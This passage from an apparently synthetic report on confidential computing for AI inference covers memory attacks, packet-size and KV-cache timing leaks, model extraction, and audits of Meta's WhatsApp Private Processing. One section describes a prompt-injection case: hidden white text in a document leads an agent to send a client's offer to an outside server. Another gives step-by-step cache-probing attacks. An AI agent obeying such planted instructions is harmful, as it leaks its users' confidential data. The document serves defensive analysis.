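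*SecDDR* (2022) proposes reducing the overhead by adding some security logic to the memory modules. When the server starts, the processor and the memory agree on a shared key, and the memory proves its identity with a certificate. They then exchange encrypted authentication codes along with the data. If an interposer alters or replays data, a check should fail.

This would address active attacks like Battering RAM and DDRop. It would probably not stop a passive attack by itself if the data encryption stayed deterministic, because a listener changes nothing that the codes could detect. The TCB would also grow to include the security logic on each module, so the customer would have to trust the companies that make and certify the memory.

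Even if Intel or AMD adopted a complete solution now, existing servers would still have the weakness. *TEE Anchor* concludes that waiting for a hardware fix is unrealistic as of 2026. Until there is one, providers have to rely on physical security, and clients have to rely on location checks.

### EnclaveX's claim and RAND's requirement

Schambach and colleagues include memory probing among the threats that EnclaveX covers. This claim is too broad for SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP as they stand. It holds against an attacker who reads a memory module looking for a plaintext prompt, because they will find ciphertext. But software such as EnclaveX cannot change how the processor encrypts its memory. On the server processors that TEE.fail and DDRop affect, an attacker can use repetition in the ciphertext to extract keys, or replay old ciphertext.

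RAND's fourth and fifth security levels for model weights, SL4 and SL5, both require TEEs that resist physical attacks. A developer at SL4 should be able to withstand normal operations by the most capable state agencies, and a developer at SL5 should be able to withstand even their top-priority operations.

None of the tested platforms meets that requirement by itself. A state agency could easily afford an interposer, and it may be able to recruit a technician or intercept a shipment of memory. Model owners who want SL4 or SL5 with current processors also need guards, locked cages, tamper detection and control of the supply chain. These measures would give the weights some protection even without a TEE, but the TEE still keeps out remote administrators.

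A model owner can buy this kind of security for its own data centre, and perhaps negotiate it with a cloud provider. It is much harder to get when the weights run on a customer's premises, because the customer controls both the host's software and physical access to the server, and can take as long as it likes over an attack. A location check would not reveal the attack, since the machine would still be in the customer's building, where the model owner agreed to put it.

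## What traffic, shared caches and enclosed software can still reveal

The settlement can still leak even if the processor has none of the flaws described so far, nobody has tampered with the memory, and the lawyer's client checks every attestation correctly. The guarantee does not cover some leakage, such as message lengths and timing, and it does not stop the program in the TEE from sending data anywhere its code permits.

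### What packet sizes and timing reveal

Chat services usually stream an answer, sending each token as soon as the model produces it. Encryption hides the text of the token but not its length, because the encrypted message is as long as the original plus a constant. An internet provider or the owner of a café's Wi-Fi can record the size and time of every packet. A malicious host can too, because it carries all of the TEE's traffic. A privacy relay like the one in *OpenPcc*'s design would hide the lawyer's address from the host, but the lawyer's internet provider would still see the address and the packets.

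In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested how much such an observer could learn from 28 commercial models. They wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, sent each version 100 times, and mixed in 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They then trained three kinds of classifier (a decision-tree method, a recurrent neural network and a small language model) to pick out the money-laundering conversations from packet sizes and times. The test used 20 versions of the question that the classifiers had not seen.

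The score was the area under the precision-recall curve, where 100% is perfect and guessing gives about 50%. The best classifier for each model scored above 97% for 17 of the 28 models. The lowest score was 71.2%, for Amazon's Nova Lite. The classifiers usually needed only packet sizes.

Real conversations about money laundering are rare, so false alarms matter a great deal. Suppose there are 10,000 other conversations for each one on the target topic. If the classifier catches a share r of the target conversations and wrongly flags a share f of the others, the share of its alarms that are correct is

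r / (r + 10,000·f).

For 17 models, McDonald and Bar Or project that an observer could catch 20% of the target conversations with every alarm correct. For several of these models, the projected share of correct alarms drops to 10.5% if the observer wants to catch half of the conversations. A single false alarm among about 2,300 test questions would produce that figure. The projection of 100% correct alarms therefore seems to mean that the classifier raised no false alarms on a test of about that size. Its actual false-alarm rate could easily be 1 in 5,000, and then only 9% of its alarms would be correct. McDonald and Bar Or advise a conservative reading, but also note that an observer could become more confident by watching several conversations from the same person.

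*A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) reports a later and broader test. From packet data alone, a classifier identified the responding model among ten candidates with 97.7% accuracy, and the kind of prompt among six with 76.7%. For teams of cooperating AI agents, it identified the task among ten categories with up to 90.7% accuracy. An observer of ordinary internet traffic would probably do worse, because the researchers ran the models themselves and the classifier only had to choose from a known list.

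### How token lengths narrow down a reply

To see why sizes are informative, suppose the lawyer asks whether to take an offer, and an observer is considering six possible replies. For simplicity, each word is one token and spaces don't count.

| Possible reply | Letters in each token | Total |
|---|---|---|
| You should accept it | 3, 6, 6, 2 | 17 |
| You should reject it | 3, 6, 6, 2 | 17 |
| You could settle now | 3, 5, 6, 3 | 17 |
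| You should demand more | 3, 6, 6, 4 | 19 |
| Do not accept this | 2, 3, 6, 4 | 15 |
| They must pay damages | 4, 4, 3, 7 | 18 |

The observer records packets of 105, 108, 108 and 104 bytes. *NetEcho* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found that DeepSeek's chatbot added 102 bytes to each token. Subtracting 102 from each packet gives token lengths of 3, 6, 6 and 2 bytes, which only the first two replies match. The observer now knows that the lawyer is being advised either to accept or to reject something, but not which.

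Real answers are much longer, and far fewer texts fit a longer sequence of lengths. The observer also has to know how the model splits words. For example, DeepSeek splits "severability" into pieces of 5 and 7 letters, while GPT splits it into 2, 3 and 7.

If the service sends all four tokens in one packet, the observer learns only the total of 17 letters, and three replies remain possible. If it pads every token to 16 letters, every packet is 118 bytes and all six replies remain possible. Padding increases the traffic from 425 to 472 bytes, about 11%.

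### What padding and batching cost

Padding adds relatively little traffic in this example because the fixed overhead is already much larger than the text, but it doesn't hide the number of tokens or their timing. Batching also hides some of the timing, but it adds a delay. At 50 tokens a second, sending tokens in groups of five would delay the first one by 80 milliseconds. Sending a 300-token answer all at once would hide everything except its length and total time, but the lawyer would wait six seconds to see any of it.

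McDonald and Bar Or tested three defences on GPT-4o mini, which was unusually hard to protect:

- Adding random padding lowered the classifier's score from 97.5% to 92.9%.
- Sending tokens in groups of five lowered it from 98.2% to 94.8%. For most other models they tried, this removed most of the risk.
- Inserting fake packets lowered it from 98.1% to 93.3%, and typically doubled or tripled the traffic.

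The researchers think random padding probably makes the attack impractical with current techniques. After they took their measurements, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral and xAI deployed fixes, all by November 2025. Some other providers declined to.

A model provider's fix may not reach the user, because many companies build their own chatbots on a provider's programming interface (API), as the company behind the lawyer's assistant might. Zhang and colleagues trained a classifier to sort conversations over several kinds of connection into ten medical or ten legal topics.

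| Connection | Medical topics identified | Legal topics identified |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own chatbot, one token per packet | 98.2% | 92.9% |
| DeepSeek's API, one to three tokens per packet | 93.7% | 88.7% |
| GPT-4o's API, about two tokens per packet | 73.0% | 80.7% |
| A chatbot built on GPT, one token per packet | 92.0% | 89.2% |

The chatbot in the last row receives tokens in groups but sends them to the user one at a time, which undoes the provider's batching. A confidential service that encrypts answers all the way from the TEE to the client avoids this if the software in the TEE does the padding and batching.

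Zhang and colleagues also used language models to reconstruct whole conversations from traffic, and report recovering about 70% of the information on average. They count a reconstruction as successful at 50% similarity in meaning, so it can be closer to a loose paraphrase than a transcript. The attacker needs a collection of similar conversations with the same application, which anyone with an account could create.

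Stronger protection sends packets of equal size at a constant rate. *The Inevitability of Side-Channel Leakage in Encrypted Traffic* (2026) reports that Tamaraw, a strong defence for the anonymity network Tor, increased delays by 78% and bandwidth use by 135% for web browsing. Text uses little bandwidth, so a chat service could probably handle the extra traffic, but the delay would be harder to accept.

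### How a shared cache leaks prompts

Other users of the service can also learn about the settlement, without seeing any of the lawyer's traffic. A model has to process the whole prompt before it writes its first token. For each token, it computes lists of numbers called keys and values, which it uses when processing later tokens. Inference servers store these in a key-value (KV) cache so that the model does not have to recompute them at every step.

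Many servers also reuse the cache between requests. If two prompts begin with the same text, the server can skip processing that text for the second one. Addagada (2026), in *Governing the KV Cache*, measured the effect with Qwen2.5-7B on an NVIDIA A100 GPU. When prompts shared their first 2,119 tokens, the first output token took 149.6 milliseconds without the cache and 32.8 with it.

This speed depends on what other people have recently sent. Suppose the law firm starts its prompts with "Draft a settlement between Harbour Foods and", and someone on the other side of a different dispute knows this. That person opens an account with the same assistant and proceeds as follows:

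1. Send the firm's opening, followed by a guess at the next name.
2. Measure the time to the first token.
3. If the answer comes unusually fast, conclude that somebody recently sent the same text. Otherwise, try another name.

In *Mirage*, Yan and Zhang (2026) ran three published attacks of this kind. Against an undefended DeepSeek model with 14 billion weights, one of them, EarlyBird, picked out the first token of a hidden name or similar detail from 467 candidates in 92.4% of cases. Against a model with 1.8 billion weights, it succeeded in only 6.2%, because a small model processes prompts so fast that the time saved is hard to distinguish from noise.

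Some servers match the cache only in blocks of 16 tokens, so an attacker has to guess a whole block at once. For free text, Addagada estimates about 10⁸³ possibilities per block. But in a standard form, the attacker may already know everything in the block except one name or account number. Testing one suspected value then takes a single request, whatever the block size.

*CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) tested live services for shared caches in late 2025. OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks all kept different customers' caches separate when Fahey connected to them directly. But all three shared caches between users when requests went through OpenRouter, a gateway that forwards many users' requests under its own accounts. Every test request hit another user's cache at Groq, and 4.8% did at OpenAI. Some providers' responses also include the number of tokens read from the cache, so an attacker may not need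 to measure response times.

The providers had separated accounts, but all of OpenRouter's users shared one. The company behind the lawyer's assistant could make the same mistake by putting all its users on one account at a confidential inference service. A TEE wouldn't prevent the resulting attack, since the attacker only sends ordinary requests and times the answers.

### Isolating or wiping the cache

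The server can isolate users by mixing a secret value for each user, called a salt, into the labels it uses to look up cached text. If σ is the user's salt and H is a hash function, the label of the first block is H(σ ‖ first 16 tokens), and each later label is a hash of the previous label and the next 16 tokens. Two users who send identical text then get different labels, so they never hit each other's cache entries. In Yan and Zhang's tests, isolation reduced the success rate of all three attacks to between 0 and 1%.

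Isolating users also prevents them from reusing each other's cached work. *CacheSolidarity* (2026) cites earlier work in which up to 30% of prompt openings recurred across users. In Yan and Zhang's tests, isolating every user increased the median time to first token by 44–46% on the 14-billion-parameter model.

Yan and Zhang propose an alternative, also called Mirage, which keeps the cache shared but delays some answers so that a hit looks like a miss. The delays start when it detects many different continuations of the same sensitive opening, a sign that someone is guessing. It nearly stopped the three attacks and slowed ordinary public prompts by less than 1.5%.

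Mirage is less suitable for a confidential service. By default, it allows one new guess on each opening without delay, and Addagada's attacker needs only one guess to confirm a suspicion. The component that counts guesses has to examine prompts, so it would need to run inside the TEE. Yan and Zhang also assume a secure hypervisor, but a malicious one might be able to tell cache hits from misses by timing the encrypted traffic between the CPU and GPU.

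Addagada suggests a form of isolation that keeps more of the cache's speed by salting the prompt only from the point where users' texts start to differ. An assistant's standard instructions could then stay in a shared cache, while a user's private text, such as the settlement, went into a private one. For 2,000 shared tokens and 119 private ones, Addagada estimates by calculation that this would keep 93% of the time saved, but nobody has yet measured the method on a real server.

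*OpenPcc*'s design wipes the cache and the decrypted prompt before the response leaves the inference node. This stops later users from probing for the settlement and leaves less for someone who breaks into the node afterwards. But the server has to process the whole conversation again whenever the lawyer asks a follow-up question. Wiping also doesn't separate two requests that the server is handling at the same time, so it works best with a salt.

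### Unsafe software with a valid attestation

Attestation shows which program is running, not that the program is safe. Here are three ways the lawyer's settlement could escape from an approved program:

- **A parsing bug.** Another user uploads a malformed document, and a flaw in the code that reads it lets that user run commands inside the CVM. The attacker's code reads the settlement from memory and returns it as if it were the model's answer.
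- **A logging call.** A developer writes failed requests to an error log to make debugging easier. The log goes to a monitoring service outside the TEE, and so does the settlement if the request fails.
- **A compromised library.** An attacker adds a few lines to a package that the inference server uses. The lines copy prompts to an outside address, and every reproducible build faithfully includes them.

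In the first case, the attestation may not change even after the break-in, because the hardware and boot software measured the program when it started. The host can't detect the stolen text, which leaves in an encrypted response. An operator of an ordinary server could inspect its memory for signs of an intrusion, but a TEE also blocks the operator's security tools from reading the memory it protects.

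A firewall rule inside the CVM that allows connections only to clients and a few named services would stop the log and the library from sending data elsewhere. It would not stop the parsing attack, which uses a client's own connection. Running each user's request in a separate process or CVM would help against that attack, but it would use more memory and make requests harder to batch.

### Prompt injection and tool calls

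The enclosed software can also leak data even if its code has no bugs. Many assistants now work as agents, in which the model can call tools such as web search, email or a database. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that the model will read.

Suppose the lawyer asks an agent to compare the settlement with a draft from the other side. The draft contains a line of white text on a white background, telling the agent to open a web address with the client's highest acceptable offer added to the end. The model follows the instruction and calls its web tool. The CVM encrypts and sends the request, and the number appears in the log of the other side's web server. The attestation remains valid because the approved software did what its design allows.

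*When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026), a survey of confidential computing for AI agents, explains why this is hard to prevent. Ordinary software follows fixed code and treats a document as data, but an agent's model decides which tools to call based on everything it reads, including the document. The survey cites EchoLeak, a 2025 exploit in which one malicious email could make Microsoft Copilot send out sensitive data without the user doing anything.

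They divide attackers into four classes, and a TEE helps against each to a different degree.

| Class | What the attacker controls | Example for the lawyer | What a TEE can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1, external attacker | No privileged software, only inputs and outside observation | The other side, with its hidden instruction | Little, since the model may still follow the instruction |
| A2, compromised co-tenant | Another workload in the same cloud | A neighbouring virtual machine that watches cache timing | Block direct access to memory, but not every side channel |
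| A3, malicious infrastructure operator | The hypervisor, management tools and storage | The cloud provider | Keep memory confidential and prove which code is running |
| A4, compromised agent | One of several cooperating agents | A research agent that passes on false information | Prove the agent's identity, but not its honesty |

Confidential computing mainly targets A3. An attacker who only watches network packets or times a shared cache controls no privileged software, so they belong in A1, where a TEE helps least. *OpenPcc* leaves prompt injection out of scope.

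A tool policy can reduce the risk. Forough and colleagues describe how Omega, the system that divides a CVM into privilege levels, also controls which tools an agent may use. The TEE protects such a policy from the host, but the policy still has to be strict enough to limit leaks. An agent that may search only a database of court decisions has far fewer ways to leak a settlement than one that may open any web address. If the agent needs both the settlement and the open web, the operator could require the lawyer's approval for each outgoing request, though this works only if the lawyer reads the requests.

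### Copying a model through its answers

Each answer a model gives customers reveals something about its weights, and no TEE can close this leak because the service exists to provide those answers. Suppose a very simple model computes y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b, where w₁, w₂ and b are secret numbers. A customer can copy it exactly with three ordinary queries. The input (0, 0) returns 1, so b is 1. The input (1, 0) returns 3, so w₁ is 2. The input (0, 1) returns 6, so w₂ is 5.

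A large language model is much harder to copy exactly. At two bytes each, 70 billion weights take up about 1.1 trillion bits. A token from a vocabulary of 152,000 carries at most about 17 bits. If the weights contained no redundancy, an attacker would need at least 65 billion tokens of output to determine them all, or more than 200 million answers of 300 tokens. Real weights contain some redundancy, and a service that also returns token probabilities reveals more per answer, so the true minimum could be lower. The calculation also leaves out the work of deriving the weights from the answers, which may be the harder problem.

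A thief may not need the exact weights. It is easier to collect many questions and answers and train another model to imitate them. The copy has different weights and is probably worse overall, but it might be good enough for the tasks the thief cares about.

Owners can limit how many questions each customer asks, return only text, and look for customers who seem to be collecting training data. Confidential inference makes such customers harder to detect because it hides all prompts from the operator, including a thief's. The owner could put a detector inside the TEE that reports only suspicious accounts. But the detector would have to read every prompt, so it would add to the TCB, and users would want to know exactly what it reports.

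## Deployed services, audits and critics

Apple, Google and Meta all run AI features for the public inside TEEs. Users cannot inspect the servers, so they have to rely on what the companies publish and what auditors report.

### Three services compared

Google's counterpart to Apple's Private Cloud Compute is Private AI Compute. In April 2025, Meta announced Private Processing for message summaries and writing suggestions in WhatsApp, according to sysdesign-wiki's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025). The table uses *OpenPcc* as its source for Apple and Google. For Meta, it uses two audits, NCC Group's *Security and Privacy Assessment* (Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues, 2025) and Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025).

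| | Apple | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Apple's own chips | AMD processors with SEV-SNP, and Google's own AI chips (TPUs) | AMD processors with SEV-SNP, and NVIDIA GPUs |
| Root of trust | Apple | AMD and Google | AMD and NVIDIA |
| Where the user's encryption ends | At the inference node | At the inference node | At an attested "orchestrator", which passes the text to attested model servers |
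| Data kept after the request | None | None | None |
| What outsiders can inspect | Server images in a public log, and part of the source code | Neither binaries nor source code | Hashes of server images in a public log, with release of the images planned |

Researchers can use Apple's log to examine the software Apple says it runs, but they cannot rebuild that software from source. Google publishes less, so outsiders depend on Google's description and on any auditors it allows in.

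Meta has since extended its design to ordinary chat. On 13 May 2026, it announced Incognito Chat, which runs conversations with its assistant inside a TEE (*The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats*, 2026). Until then, Meta could read what people wrote to Meta AI, even inside WhatsApp. In October, *Risky* (2026), a post on the personal blog A Plebe's Site, quoted a columnist as saying that Meta would soon add an encrypted mode to its Muse agent. This mode will probably be harder to secure because agents can use outside tools.

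### How Meta summarises a private chat

Suppose the lawyer has a long list of unread WhatsApp messages in a group with a client and a colleague, and taps a button to summarise them. Bakos Lang and colleagues describe what happens next:

1. The phone gets an access token from Meta. Meta signs the token without seeing its final form, so it cannot later use the token to recognise the lawyer.
2. The phone collects the text of the messages and the senders' names. It leaves out photos, recordings and messages that have disappeared.
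3. The phone contacts the orchestrator through a relay run by Fastly, an outside network company. Fastly sees the phone's address but not the text. Meta's gateway, which receives the traffic from Fastly, sees neither.
4. The phone checks the orchestrator's attestation, along with a proof signed by another outside company, Cloudflare, that the server's image is in the public log. It then sends the messages.
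5. The orchestrator decrypts the messages inside its CVM and forwards them to a model in another CVM, which writes the summary. A second model checks that the summary meets Meta's standards before it goes back to the phone.

Meta should not be able to single out the lawyer unless Fastly or Cloudflare helps it. Bakos Lang and colleagues point out that both companies have contracts with Meta but not with WhatsApp's users. The main deterrent to collusion is the damage to their reputations if anyone found out.

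Meta writes the WhatsApp app, which carries out all the checks on the phone. The app's source code is not public, and although anyone can reverse-engineer the compiled program, doing so takes a lot of work. Like Cohere's customers, WhatsApp's users therefore rely on the operator's own code to check the operator's servers.

### What the two audits covered

Meta hired both firms and gave them access to its source code.

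| | Trail of Bits | NCC Group |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | 12 engineer-weeks in February 2025, plus five days checking fixes | 115 person-days in the first half of 2025 |
| Method | Code and document review, and tests on deployed machines | Mostly code review, with some tests in development environments |
| Findings | 28, of which 8 were high severity | 21 |
| Result | 16 resolved, 4 partly resolved, 8 unresolved | 16 fixed, 1 not fixed, 4 accepted as risks |
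| Not examined | Physical attacks, Fastly's relay, Cloudflare's monitor, and AMD's and NVIDIA's firmware and drivers | The outside companies' services and procedures, and the many software packages that Meta's code depends on |

Neither firm found a sign that Meta could read messages during processing or kept them afterwards. NCC Group's remaining open findings were all low-risk or informational.

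heise online's *Writing Help* adds the two totals together and reports 49 vulnerabilities. The number of separate flaws is smaller, because the firms found several of the same ones. For example, both noticed that the phone did not properly check the version of AMD's firmware. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) also classes 12 of its 28 findings as informational, so they are not all vulnerabilities in the usual sense.

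### Flaws that left the attestation valid

Several flaws would have let a malicious host attack the CVM without changing its measurement. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) explains two of them.

The confidential virtual machine read a configuration file that the measurement did not cover. An insider could have used the file to set LD_PRELOAD, an environment variable that makes a Linux program load an extra library when it starts. That library could have copied every message to another server while phones continued to accept the attestation. Meta now allows only a fixed set of environment variables and restricts the characters they can contain.

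The measurement also left out the ACPI tables, which describe the hardware to the operating system. A malicious hypervisor could have used the tables to describe a fake device with access to the CVM's memory, and the guest would have granted it. Meta's new bootloader compares the tables with an expected hash, which is now part of the measurement.

NCC Group found that the hypervisor could attach extra network cards to the CVM, through which private data could leak. It also found that phones would accept an old server image indefinitely, even one with known flaws. Cloudflare's proofs for CVM images now expire after three weeks, so phones could still accept a flawed image until its proof expires, unless somebody revokes it sooner.

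Meta's model servers also did not verify the GPU's attestation, so a host might have attached an unprotected GPU. The servers now check the attestation before the main service starts.

Another flaw threatened the lawyer's anonymity. Meta supplied the key for the outer layer of encryption, which its gateway removes. Meta could have given the lawyer's phone a unique key, then recognised the lawyer's requests by the key that decrypted them. Phones now get this key from Fastly.

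Trail of Bits also found that attestations did not expire. An attacker who had once stolen a TEE's attestation and TLS key could have impersonated that TEE from anywhere. Meta added the phone's TLS nonce to each attestation, which prevents this replay but not the relay attack that Sardar and colleagues later found. Trail of Bits recommends using a value derived from the TLS handshake instead of the nonce.

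### What remained open

Trail of Bits opens its blog post by saying that Meta patched all the vulnerabilities that compromised WhatsApp's privacy model, but the audit lists two of the eight high-severity findings as only partly resolved.

Outsiders cannot rebuild Meta's confidential virtual machine (CVM) images from source. Meta has moved its model server to the open-source vLLM and keeps records of where its software comes from. This helps Meta check its own builds, but independent reviewers still cannot confirm that the published source matches the running program.

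Phones accepted any genuine AMD processor, not only those in Meta's data centres, so an attacker with one stolen signing key could have forged attestations. Meta now records the identity of each server's chip when it enrols the server, and publishes a hash of the chip's certificate in Cloudflare's log. Hess and colleagues object that this does not show whether somebody tampered with the chip before Meta enrolled it.

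The two firms disagree about how much this matters. Bakos Lang and colleagues considered hardware attacks infeasible as long as the log included device identifiers. Hess and colleagues wanted tamper-evident protection for the servers and records of who had handled each processor. The later interposer attacks support Hess and colleagues' more cautious view. The list of chips also cannot protect users from Meta itself.

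One unresolved finding from Hess and colleagues is that a host could learn the text from cache activity while the model server splits it into tokens. They rated this risk as informational, but TDXRay later recovered prompts from the same step on Intel processors. Although that doesn't prove that Meta's AMD servers leak text in the same way, the finding now looks more serious than its rating and is worth re-examining.

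The audit also recommended switching off SMT, which Meta then did on its hosts. StackWarp, an attack that relies on SMT, became public the following year.

Both audits examined the code for message summaries as it stood in the first half of 2025. Incognito Chat came a year later and uses the same infrastructure, but its own code could contain new mistakes. The audits also predate Fabricked, BreakFAST, Staleus and Mior.

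Phones can refuse servers that lack the fixes for these attacks, but Trail of Bits notes that WhatsApp sets the minimum firmware versions in the app's source code. Meta therefore seems to need an app update to raise them, and a user who puts off the update could still connect to a vulnerable server.

### *OpenPcc*'s scorecard

*OpenPcc* grades six existing designs and its own system on seven properties. The table shows its grades for the industry designs and its own system. The Anthropic entry refers to the white paper with Pattern Labs, which describes a design rather than a running service.

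| Property | Apple | Google | Anthropic | OpenPcc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption up to the inference node | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| No data kept after the request | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Reproducible builds | Partly | No | No | Yes |
| User anonymity | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Remote attestation | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Root of trust separate from the operator | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
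| Commercially available hardware | No | Partly | Partly | Yes |

OpenPcc is the only system that scores seven out of seven, but its prototype still lacks a reproducible image and the privacy relay, so a fair score for the prototype would be at most five.

Some other marks in the table contradict the text. The table lists Google as having a separate root of trust, but the text says that Google, like Apple, operates its own. A mark of "partly" would be more accurate, because AMD vouches for the processor and Google for the TPU. The table also lists Anthropic's design as lacking remote attestation, although the text says that all three industry designs provide it.

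The OpenPcc paper doesn't grade Meta, but on the auditors' evidence Meta would get full marks for data retention, attestation, a separate root of trust and commercially available hardware. It would also get full marks for anonymity, provided Fastly does not collude with it. It would get only partial marks for encryption, because the orchestrator decrypts messages before the model server receives them, and would fall short on reproducible builds. These marks are about as good as those of OpenPcc's own prototype.

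Adding up the marks is not very informative because the properties matter to different people. Commercially available hardware is important to a company that wants to build its own service, and it makes independent testing easier. The root of trust affects whether Apple can read the lawyer's prompt, but the hardware's availability does not directly affect this.

### When the operator makes its own chips

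*OpenPcc* objects mainly that Apple both runs the service and certifies the hardware. Apple's public log does not remove this problem, because a phone identifies the image a server is running by a signature that traces back to Apple. If Apple certified a dishonest server, the phone would still receive a valid signature for an image in the log.

Suppose a government secretly orders Apple and Meta to read the lawyer's requests. Apple could certify a machine that records everything it receives. Meta cannot issue AMD's certificates, so it would have to exploit a flaw in the processor or tamper with the hardware. This is the benefit of the separation of roles that Schneier on Security describes.

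But the difference is smaller than it appears, because either company could bypass attestation by changing its software on the phone. Meta also has physical access to its servers, and AMD does not promise protection against physical attacks. AMD's independence therefore mainly protects users against Meta's remote administrators, and against an order that Meta could otherwise carry out in software alone.

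Because Apple makes its own chips, it isn't exposed to flaws in AMD's security processor, can design the hardware for a single purpose, and has fewer outside suppliers to check. Unmitigated Risk makes a similar point about AWS Nitro Enclaves, calling them an exception among TEEs because AWS built them for the cloud rather than adapting a desktop technology.

Audits can partly make up for the lack of an independent root of trust. NCC Group reviewed AWS's claims about Nitro in 2023, so customers don't have to rely only on AWS's word. But an audit describes a system as it was when it was reviewed, while an independent chip maker's key is involved in every attestation. An independent root of trust is therefore the better choice for users who mainly worry about the operator, though a well-designed chip from the operator may be just as good for those who mainly fear outside hackers.

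### Whether AI belongs in encrypted messaging

WhatsApp uses end-to-end encryption, so only the devices at each end of a conversation can read it. In *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*, Portnoy and Klosowski (2026) of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, warn that AI features make this restriction less clear. They are less concerned about AI that runs entirely on the user's device. In separate guidance, EFF says that users must have an accessible way to turn off AI access, and that an AI built into a device should never read encrypted conversations unless the user opts in.

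Tech Policy Press' *Can Bots Read Your Encrypted Messages* argues that server-side AI stretches the meaning of "end" in end-to-end encryption, and concludes that a TEE cannot provide the same strict confidentiality. This is correct as a comparison of guarantees, because end-to-end encryption doesn't require users to trust the server at all, while a TEE requires them to trust its chips, its software and whoever guards the building.

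*AI and Secure Messaging Don't Mix*, an article by dkg for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), goes beyond the argument that companies oversell TEEs and argues that TEEs may fail. It lists three guarantees that Meta's service must provide at the same time: nobody can copy data off the machine, the machine runs the expected software, and the user's device can verify this. It calls the foundations of confidential cloud computing shaky, especially against an adversary as powerful as Meta. The evidence supports this for physical attacks, because Meta owns the servers, but is weaker for an insider who has only remote access to fully patched machines.

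Trail of Bits argues that TEEs can support private AI features if developers are rigorous, because the flaws it found were in Meta's implementation, not the basic idea. However, the audit did not test physical attacks or AMD's firmware, so it does not show whether the hardware would withstand an attack by Meta.

In *Meta AI's Incognito Chat*, Barczentewicz defends TEEs as the most credible way to combine advanced AI with reasonable data safety, though he calls Meta's transparency "still partial". *TEEs Are The Worst They'll Ever Be* points out that Signal, the privacy-minded encrypted messenger, also relies on TEEs to find which of a user's contacts have an account, but this involves contact details, not the text of messages.

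Much of this disagreement comes from comparing TEEs with different alternatives. Incognito Chat replaces a chatbot whose conversations Meta could read, so it improves privacy even if the TEE is imperfect. Summarizing messages sends them to a server, when previously only the participants could read them, so EFF's objection is much stronger for summaries. When the lawyer requests a summary, the client's messages also go to the server, even though the client didn't request it.

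Running the model on the phone would avoid the problem. Bakos Lang and colleagues report that Meta's summariser used Llama 3 8B, which would take up about 4 gigabytes when compressed. A recent high-end phone could probably hold it, but many cheaper phones could not. The best models are far too large, so local processing is a more realistic alternative for summaries than for a general assistant.

Confer, an AI assistant run by Signal creator Moxie Marlinspike, is more open than Meta's TEE service. According to an Ars Technica article reproduced by SoylentNews, Confer runs entirely on open-source software inside a TEE, and users can verify cryptographically which software it is running. It encrypts stored conversations with a key that stays on the user's device. The service was still running in late November 2026, according to Constantin (2026) in *Marlinspike says AI safety builds 'a machinery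 of mass surveillance'*. Confer's open code addresses the complaint about secret code, but users still have to trust the hardware.

### Digital sovereignty

Some European governments and companies hope that confidential computing will let them use foreign cloud providers without giving up control of their data. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) names Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) among those who question whether confidential computing can provide this "digital sovereignty". The article discusses the relay flaw in attested TLS but also says that the core issue of trusting the hardware manufacturer remains.

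A German ministry that uses TEEs depends on American companies such as Intel, AMD or NVIDIA, and a better handshake could fix the relay flaw without changing that. The best reply to this criticism is that the ministry would depend on an American processor in an ordinary cloud too, and would also have to trust the cloud provider's administrators. A TEE can remove those administrators from the TCB, which improves the ministry's position without giving it full sovereignty. The criticism is therefore about overselling and does not show that TEEs fail.

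### Whether ordinary software controls matter more

Another criticism is that companies would protect users better by improving ordinary security, such as code review, access rules and testing, than by buying special hardware. The Meta audits partly support this. Most of Trail of Bits' eight high-severity findings were missing checks in Meta's software, and none was a processor flaw. Trail of Bits says that tests with deliberately bad inputs could have caught many of the problems it found.

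But both firms left AMD's firmware and services out of scope, so the audits can't show that software matters more than hardware. Researchers who examined AMD's firmware and processors found serious flaws. Software checks and hardware isolation also depend on each other. A strict list of permitted settings inside the CVM would achieve little if the hypervisor could read the CVM's memory.

However well ordinary controls are engineered, the operator can also change them, or a court can order it to. According to the article on Confer, a court ordered OpenAI to keep all ChatGPT users' logs, including deleted chats. A service that can't read conversations and doesn't store them has no such logs to keep. A court could still order the operator to install a program that keeps logs, but phones would reject that program unless it appeared in the public log.

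A TEE also prevents the operator's staff from reading conversations flagged by a safety system, as they ordinarily could. Barczentewicz thinks the benefits of a TEE justify losing this control. Meta's summary service uses a second model inside a TEE to check the output instead of staff review, so employees don't see the text and cannot catch that model's mistakes.
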